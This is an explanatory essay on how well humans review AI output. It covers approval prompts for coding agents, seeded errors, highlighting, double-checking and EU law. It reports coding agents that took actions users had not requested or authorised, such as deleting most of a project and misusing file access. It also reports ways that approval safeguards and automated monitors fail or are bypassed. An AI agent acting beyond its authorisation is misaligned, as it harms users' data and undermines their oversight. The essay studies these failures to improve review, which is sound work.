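Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like the habituation in the app-store experiment, where students rejected fewer risky apps after weeks of seeing the same warning design.

But the decline explains few of the misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% of the commands, as they did early on, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and would still have missed about 874 instead of 910. Even near the start, about five in six testers approved a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous.

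This calculation may still understate the effect of habituation, because some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" in other coding agents, and "early" may include several requests. But the later decline may overstate how much individual testers changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

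One possible explanation for the early misses is that the testers did not understand what they were approving. The students in the app-store experiment, who rejected most of the risky apps at first, had a short list of permissions to refuse, but the testers had no such list. The testers are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's text and as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who tests websites for a living may never have learned to recognize a deletion command.

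Low stakes are another possible explanation for the approvals. The code and files didn't belong to the testers, and they knew they were in a study. A tester who understood that a command would erase everything might still approve it, reasoning that nobody would lose anything and that refusing might hold up the session. The vendor could have separated these explanations by asking each tester immediately afterwards what the command would have done.

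An independent experiment suggests that low stakes alone don't produce such a low catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one condition, 34 participants decided whether to approve each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

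Nothing was at stake here either, but participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions while approving 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They averaged about eight seconds per decision. Nearly a third of their approvals of unrequested actions were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

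Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, which may be why people without technical training did so much better than Anthropic's testers. But the experiments differed in other ways. Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, and they had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Nearly four in ten of the actions they saw were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People often missed rare tools and weapons in the visual-search experiments, so the difference in rarity alone could have widened the gap.

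### Can Anthropic's comparison be trusted?

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would use the automated check by default instead of asking users to approve each action. A low human catch rate made that change look safer, so Anthropic had a reason to make manual approval look bad. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the testers' decisions.

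The choice of dangerous commands matters most, because the 89% would overstate how well the check works if they resembled the cases that Anthropic's engineers had in mind when they built it. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check caught 83% of 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. That is close enough to 89% to give some reassurance, though 52 cases is a small sample.

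Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Without that number, nobody can calculate their sensitivity, so it isn't clear whether they couldn't recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse. Anthropic doesn't report any measure of reading either, such as review time, eye movements or recall, so we don't know whether the testers who approved the commands skimmed them, failed to understand them, or understood them and didn't care.

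Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the basic result. He wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

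People were working on their own projects in these sessions, so low stakes can't explain the harm. But users chose whether to keep manual approval, and those who kept it may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions also weren't a random sample. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval prevents most harm, but it doesn't measure how closely people read.

Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier post described automated checking as arguably a step backwards for anyone who does examine every action. The testers show what approval is like when people click through requests during other work, as most users probably do.

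### What happens when approval fails?

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The other 132 described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known damage.

Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often in what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. The two groups overlap slightly.

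This is different from skimming a text, because with requests turned off the reviewer had nothing to read. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task was over, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. The reports fit that explanation but can't show how often this happens, because people are more likely to post about losing a folder than about spotting a dangerous request and refusing it. There is also no count of the sessions in which blanket approval caused no trouble.

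Users couldn't fully recover files or secrets in 40% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible. Harm also spread beyond the project folder in 42% of the reports, so checking the project afterwards would have missed some of it.

### Who still reviews the code?

After the agent finishes, its code usually goes into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the main program. The reviewer has the changes in front of her and can take her time, but she may still struggle. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research which found that understanding the changes was the hardest part of code review.

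*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
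| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

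An approval without comments doesn't prove that the reviewer didn't read the code, since good code may need no comment. Some of the decline in human review also came from company policy, not carelessness. Towards the end, the company began sending pull requests through automated review and approval, so some had no human reviewer.

Reviewers were also no more lenient with AI code than with human code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. If reviewers had simply trusted the AI more, these pull requests should have received fewer comments and merged faster. The growing volume is a more likely reason for the thinner review, although the AI-labelled changes may also have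 been harder to review in ways the comparison missed.

Other studies of AI-written code give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have produced it.
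- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for human-only work.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

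Reviewers do sometimes stop harmful code: in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer refused malicious code from an agent.

### What can a flat revert rate show?

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review declined. They also call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%.

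The merge rate is a kind of approval rate, so it can't show how closely anyone read the code. Reverts are more informative because they depend on what happens after approval, but they reveal a fault only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60. The other 40 get into the program, and developers later notice and revert 20 of them. Now suppose the reviewers get busier and catch only 30. If the code is as faulty as before, 70 faulty changes get through. Developers might still revert only 20 of them, either because the new faults are subtler or because developers have less time to look for them.

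The revert rate could also stay flat because the code improved. If AI reduces faulty changes from 100 to 57 and reviewers catch 30% of those 57, about 40 get through. Developers again notice half of these, which leads to about 20 reverts. The program is no worse, even though the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious faults, which would have forced the company to undo many more changes. He and colleagues conclude only this, and say they can't rule out harm to quality, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain. Human review may also have caught few faults before the AI push, in which case losing some of it would barely affect the number of reverts. To find out, the company would have needed to seed known faults in its pull requests before and after the push.

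## Which changes to the review task catch more errors?

Seeded errors let a company measure its reviewers' catch rate, and reviewers who know about them may also read more closely. Airports have used them for both purposes for years.

Many airport security checkpoints use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener sees a message that it was a test if she reports the threat, or that she missed it if she doesn't react in time.

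The method mainly targets skimming, because a screener who stops looking soon learns that they have missed something. It also makes threats appear more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

The best evidence that such practice improves detection comes from laboratory experiments. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to improve people's search for rare targets, and most failed. People improved after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they were told after each picture whether they were right. They kept a better decision threshold afterward, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

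The shop could try starting each shift with 20 practice drafts, ten of them faulty. Reading them would take about 13 minutes. The practice might help less with prose than with pictures.

Seeded errors do less to reduce deliberate over-reliance. Suppose the shop's reviewer has stopped reading because she thinks the drafting software almost never makes mistakes. When she misses a seeded error, she learns that faults can get past her, but not how many the software makes, because the shop planted that one.

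### How many real errors got through?

Suppose the shop plants 20 wrong return periods among a week's drafts and the reviewer catches six, a catch rate of 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. She also finds three real errors. If she catches real errors as often as planted ones, the drafts contained about 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 real errors, and she missed about seven. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this kind of calculation for faults in computer programs in the early 1970s.

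Twenty seeds are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 12% to 54%, which would put the number of real errors between about 6 and 25. The true uncertainty is wider, because luck also affects how many real errors she finds.

The shop would need about 80 seeded errors to measure a catch rate of 30% to within ten percentage points. Adding three to each queue of 300 would raise error prevalence only from 3% to about 4%, but planting all 80 would take 27 queues.

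The calculation also goes wrong if the seeds are easier to spot than the real errors. Suppose the shop had planted absurd sentences instead, and the same reviewer had caught 19 of the 20.

| | Seeds as hard as real errors | Seeds that are too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds caught | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Apparent catch rate | 30% | 95% |
| Real errors found | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated real errors present | 10 | 3.2 |
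| Estimated real errors passed | 7 | 0.2 |

With the easy seeds, the shop would conclude that almost no errors had got through. Seeds that are too hard lead it to overestimate how many got through, and they make a good reviewer look careless.

Airports face the same difficulty. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger advised airports to pool results until the sample is large enough and to use a large library of images that represent the threats screeners need to find.

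The shop could build its own library of seeds from past mistakes. Using only mistakes that customers complained about would make the test too hard, because a reviewer had already missed every one of them, so the shop should include mistakes that reviewers caught. It also needs a way to stop a reply with a missed seed before it reaches the customer.

### Squirrels in police reports

Draft One, from the police technology company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it is accurate. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that adds obvious errors, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, to each draft to make sure officers read it. Officers can't submit the report or copy the whole draft until they have removed the errors.

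This barrier stops an officer who approves drafts without looking at them, but he can get past it by skimming for something ridiculous, and real errors don't look ridiculous. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a Draft One report, covered by Australia's ABC News, which included the claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the tool on an old case. The false claim would make a much better seeded error than the squirrels, because a reader has to compare it with the recording to find the fault.

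The setting blocks any report that still contains planted errors, so the software could also measure how carefully officers read by recording how often they try to submit such a report. The guide's lists of logged events include requests for drafts, signatures and changes to the settings, but not these failed attempts. A police chief can see that every submitted report contained no planted errors, but that would be true however carelessly the officers had read.

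No public count exists of the departments that use the setting, but many apparently don't. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In Colorado, police in Arvada and Westminster had disabled it by August 2025, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it, according to Westword (2025). A public records guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, names three options that police in Campbell, California, had selected, and the planted errors weren't among them.

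Outside investigators have found little evidence of whether the setting works. In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One didn't save its original drafts, so nobody could compare them with the officers' final versions. EFF also found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards meant to stop them from submitting reports they hadn't read.

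Axon has since added an option to keep the original drafts. It is off by default, and the saved version doesn't include the planted errors, because the software adds them later. A department that turns it on could see what officers changed, but not whether they found the planted errors on the first attempt.

An outside audit of the police in Las Cruces, New Mexico, looked at finished reports. After people challenged parts of one report as inaccurate, the officer admitted he couldn't remember which sections the AI had written, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports*. In another case, the auditors found that reports by different employees shared much of their phrasing. Both findings suggest that employees edited the AI's text lightly, but neither shows what share of errors they caught.

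Draft One can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words. This too is aimed at officers who approve drafts without reading them, but they can meet the requirement without checking any facts, because moving words around counts as a change. An officer whose 400-word draft is already accurate would still have to change at least 40 words. Biro's experiment showed that reviewers can edit a draft and leave its serious error in place.

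Departments probably turn these safeguards off partly because they buy the software to save officers' time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because checking the drafts cut into the time saved. Stanley cites a randomised trial in another department in which officers with the tool finished their reports no faster than those without it.

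### Can a changing design hold attention?

Repeatedly changing how warnings look is meant to reduce habituation. In the app-store experiment, students who saw these changing warnings still rejected more risky apps than other students after three weeks, but that is too short to show whether the advantage would last for months.

Changing the design should do little to reduce deliberate over-reliance, and it slows the reviewer down. She can check the return period quickly when she knows where to find it, but has to search for it each time if it moves around. The shop also can't keep varying the wording of its replies, because the wording is what she has to approve.

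Requiring people to interact with the important words may stay effective for longer. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same message repeatedly and then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary message, repetition greatly reduced the share of people who responded to the change. More repetition did not reduce that share when the design made people interact with the field before they could continue.

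An approval screen could use the same idea, but the action must involve a comparison. If the accounts clerk has to retype the account number from the forty-first rent notice, she will look at every digit and still copy a wrong number. If she has to type it from the lease, with the notice hidden, the software can compare the two numbers and stop the payment if they differ. This takes her a few seconds and doesn't depend on her noticing the error.

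### Does judging first protect people from bad advice?

Typing the number from the lease is a simple example of forming a judgement before seeing the answer to be approved. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for techniques that make people think at a chosen point. These techniques mainly target over-reliance, because the reviewer can compare her own view with the machine's. They can also reduce skimming, because she has to study the case before she sees a finished answer and is tempted to skip that step.

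*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early test by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, gave encouraging results. Its 199 participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

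These obstacles reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, though they still followed some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those may be the reviewers who need help least.

A later experiment with doctors found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others listened and answered before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answers.

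All the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had actually set its recommendations and made them less accurate as the session went on. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, then five, and finally none. In the last stage, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

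In that last stage, there were two possible answers and the AI always recommended the wrong one, so participants could be right only by overruling it. Those who saw its advice first overruled it 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. That gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people and individuals differed widely, though the two groups followed significantly different patterns over the whole session. The result is good evidence that judging first didn't help much here, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

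The listening accuracy of participants who judged first, measured before they saw the advice, did not decline significantly over the session. In the later stages, though, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves more readily than the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. The advertised 96% may have made them assume that any disagreement was their own fault.

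The sudden drop to 0% was artificial, and the participants had no other information about the patients. The experiment also differed from the meal study in its task and participants, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Rieger and Manzey had found that advice given after a person's own assessment could reduce the harm from time pressure in luggage screening. Judging before seeing advice seems to help in only some tasks.

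One difference may be whether the person can settle a disagreement. A doctor who hears a murmur and then sees "normal" has only what she heard to weigh against a system that is supposedly right 96% of the time. The shop's reviewer can look up the policy. Before showing her the draft, the software could display the question "How many days does this customer have?" and then hold the reply if she answers 14 and the draft has 30. She would then have to resolve the conflict openly instead of silently accepting the draft.

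That design needs testing, and it works only for questions the shop thinks to ask. In Biro's experiment, asking physicians for the most urgent possible diagnosis before they saw the draft might have helped those who knew the signs of ketoacidosis but were reassured by the stomach-virus advice, though it wouldn't have helped those who didn't recognise the signs. Asking for a complete judgement every time would also take nearly as long as doing the work without the software.

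### What happens to the parts without a mark?

Highlighting is meant to draw reviewers' attention to the words that need checking, even when they skim. It can also reduce over-reliance by showing reviewers where the software may be wrong.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare products using a language model that sometimes gave incorrect information. Those who saw colours showing how confident they could be in parts of the answer spotted incorrect information much more often than those who didn't, and made more accurate decisions overall.

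The marks have to be in useful places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Highlighting the words that the language model had been least likely to choose gave no benefit over plain code. An unlikely word isn't necessarily wrong, and even if the "30" in a return period is wrong, the model might have been very likely to choose it. Highlighting the words that a programmer would probably edit led to faster work and more targeted changes.

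Readers may also stop checking unmarked text. Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tested this with pictures in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). In their first experiment, software marked 75% of the targets. People with the marks did better overall, but they missed the unmarked targets more often than people who searched without marks. In the second experiment, the marks didn't help, but did no clear harm. In both, people with marks looked at less of the picture.

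Whether highlighting helps therefore depends on how many faults it marks. Suppose the shop's reviewer catches 40% of faults without highlighting, or 3.6 of the nine in a queue. With highlighting, she catches 90% of the marked faults and only 10% of the others. If the software marks six of the nine, she catches 5.7 on average. If it marks three, she catches 3.3, fewer than without highlighting.

Marking differences from a standard text is more reliable than marking uncertainty, because the software only has to compare two texts. In the forty-first rent notice, the software would mark the single changed digit. In Utah, about half of the approved warrant affidavits closely matched another affidavit, and a judge would have had much less to read if the differences had been marked.

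Marking where a draft differs from the standard text fails when the standard text is wrong. If a shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updated the template, the outdated 30 would appear unmarked in every reply. Marking differences also helps little with new drafts, which differ from earlier ones in almost every sentence.

Draft One uses another kind of mark, for omissions. Where the audio didn't provide a necessary detail, the draft contains a bracketed instruction to insert it, and officers can't submit the report until they have dealt with the brackets. But officers can delete the brackets without adding the detail, as EFF points out, and the software can mark only the gaps it detects.

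The reviewer also needs something reliable to compare the marked passage with. According to Axon's guide, new user roles by default let officers see the transcript but not the video. An officer with that role who checks a draft against the transcript will find a sentence the model invented, but probably not a word the transcription software got wrong, because the same mistake appears in both.

### Which approvals can an organisation drop?

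All these remedies take time, and reviewers with long queues have little to spare. An organisation can give them more time by asking them to approve fewer items, which directly addresses skimming. This addresses over-reliance on the software only if the organisation uses better evidence than the reviewer's own impression of the software to decide which items need human review.

Automatic checks can catch faults that have an exact test. Software can compare every promised return period with the policy and every account number with the landlord's record, and repetition doesn't make it less thorough. Another AI model can check for faults without an exact test, but it will miss some. Anthropic's automated check, for example, let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Reviewers may also place too much trust in a passed check. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers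 assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

The remaining items differ in how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. A reply with a wrong greeting can go out unread, but someone should read a reply about an electric shock before it is sent. Sometimes mistakes can be made easier to undo. The shop could hold routine replies for an hour before sending them, and a coding agent could move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. These changes limit the harm from a careless approval, whether the reviewer skimmed the request or trusted the software too much, but they don't raise the catch rate.

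The best large test of sorting by risk is the Swedish mammography trial, in which AI-supported reading found more cancers with less work. The AI system gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on some images, so the sorting may not explain all of the improvement. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, whereas many approval workflows would leave low-risk items to software alone.

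Sorting can put drafts near the boundary in the wrong group. Suppose two of the nine faulty drafts in the shop's queue would cost $5,000 each if missed, and the other seven $50 each. With one hour for all 300 drafts, the reviewer skims them and catches a third of the faults, so the expected loss is two-thirds of $10,350, or $6,900.

Now suppose software picks out the 60 drafts that look most serious, and the other 240 go out unread. The reviewer has a minute for each of the 60 and catches 80% of their faults. If both serious faults reach her and all seven minor ones go out, the expected loss is $2,000 from the serious faults plus $350 from the minor ones, or $2,350. The loss rises if the software leaves any serious faults in the 240 unread drafts.

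| Serious faults sorted into the unread pile | Expected loss per queue |
|---|---|
| No sorting, all 300 skimmed | $6,900 |
| 0% | $2,350 |
| 10% | $3,150 |
| 30% | $4,750 |
| 60% | $7,150 |

On these assumptions, sorting is worthwhile until the software misplaces about 57% of the serious faults. That leaves a lot of room for error, but the advantage would shrink if the reviewer caught fewer than 80% of the faults in her shorter queue. Even when sorting helps on average, a customer whose complaint about a shock ends up in the unread pile is worse off than before, when she had at least a one-in-three chance that someone would notice it.

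Reading a random sample of the unread pile is a slow way to find such mistakes. If the software misplaces 10% of serious faults, a serious fault goes out unread about every five queues. A reviewer who reads ten of the 240 unread drafts each time would find one about every 120 queues. The shop can test the sorting software much faster by planting 50 drafts about injuries and counting how many reach the reviewer. This is seeding again, but it takes no reading time.

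People can also get around the sorting. Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. But according to Stanley, Axon's executives have said that agencies are "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies using the product at the time used it for all incidents. Officers also enter the incident type themselves, so they can change it to get past a block. A department can catch this by checking Axon's logs, which can show when someone was blocked, changed the incident type and then got a draft.

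Limiting the queue to 60 drafts an hour would give the reviewer a minute for each, enough to read it and check the policy, but all 300 would take five hours. Experiments with luggage images and uncrewed vehicles suggest that the extra time would improve her decisions, though they didn't involve prose.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate obstacles at important points. These proposals come from a position paper, so they still need to be tested in a real review queue.

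A cap on drafts per hour helps a reviewer who skims for lack of time. But a reviewer who already trusts the software could still approve all 60 of her drafts in the first two minutes of the hour. The shop would do better to show her how often the software is wrong.

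## Do a second approver or a legal duty to review help?

Suppose the shop has two people approve every draft, and each misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second person misses 30% of the faults that the first let through, so 9% get past both. A third person would bring that down to 2.7%.

Two reviewers' misses are usually related, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half the faults are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but both miss the same 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were unrelated. And if neither knows that the return period is now 14 days, neither will catch a reply that promises 30 days.

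A second approver can also change how closely people read. If a careful reviewer misses 30% of the faults, and the second approver only glances at the approved draft and misses 70%, then 21% get past both. If both relax and each misses 55%, about 30% get through, the same as with one careful reviewer.

### Do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the next person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

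People can also loaf when they supervise a machine together. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Cymek (2018) tracked how often people verified an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. People with a partner made fewer checks than people working alone. In one of these studies, the two partners together verified no more decisions than one person working alone.

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether it matters if the second inspector can see what the first one found. Across the two experiments, 117 people searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspectors saw none of their partner's marks. In the other, they saw marks scripted by Cymek, which were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped appearing.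 Each quarter contained nine targets.

| Targets found, out of nine | Partner's marks hidden (average of all quarters) | Partner's marks visible (last quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Pairs found far more targets than people working alone, whether or not the marks were visible. With the marks hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people as good as those working alone. Visible marks affected effort somewhat. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but this wasn't significantly less than people working alone spent.

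These people had only one task. In two earlier experiments that Cymek summarises, participants handled three tasks at once. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their checking substantially and caught fewer defects, although pairs still did better than individuals. A reviewer with a long queue is probably more like these busier participants. Her software may also show that a colleague has already approved the draft, though an organisation could easily hide that approval.

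Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a robot. They had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot marked every defect correctly for three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

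Both groups had searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same area of each board, so a log of review times and screen contents would have shown no difference between them. The students who followed the robot may have looked at the defects without taking them in, as some people did with the spacecraft readings. The evidence is thin, though, because the result depends on five defects and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

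### Does a second nurse prevent medication errors?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes*, a survey of staff who check chemotherapy, warns about diffused responsibility. It also describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. If a second nurse had independently caught 70% of the errors the first nurse missed, the reduction would have been 70%.

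 The researchers themselves doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a later systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies hadn't established whether the nurses checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, doesn't work. That goes further than the evidence allows, because results from skipped or rushed checks don't show what proper checks would achieve.

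Nurses often don't follow the double-checking procedure consistently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons. It also notes that a recorded double-check may be anything from two separate verifications to one nurse confirming what the other has just told her. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and just under half checked the dose.

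### Who caught Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake?

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relays a Financial Times investigation. A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

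The amount was nearly three times the annual output of the US economy, so a quick look was enough to see that it was absurd. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the second official skimmed the transaction, trusted the colleague who had entered it, or never looked at the amount.

Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. That employee was looking at different information from the first two, so whatever caused those two to miss the amount was less likely to matter. A third person looking at the same screen might have approved the payment too. *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Citi said a payment that large would not have gone through anyway.

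An organisation that can afford two approvers could copy this by giving them different evidence. For the forty-first rent notice, one clerk could compare the account number with the lease while another asked the bank who owned the account. A wrong number would then be approved only if both checks missed it.

### What do laws on human review require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended law, developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of this bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training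 and authority.

Neither article sets a minimum review time or catch rate. A developer could point to a warning on the screen, and an employer to a training certificate, but neither would show that anyone had read anything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias. It also argues that the duty to make people aware of this bias will be hard to enforce.

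The Act goes further for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, according to the copy of the law published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The Act's preamble suggests that a system log recording both verifications could be sufficient evidence. Such a log would not show whether either person had examined the faces.

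These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid this restriction by having an employee merely click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A record of which documents the employee opened would help the company show this, while a batch of approvals made without opening any files would count against it.

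In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract, even if the lender nominally makes the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. How often people depart from a score is therefore relevant evidence, although a careful reviewer would also rarely depart from a very accurate one.

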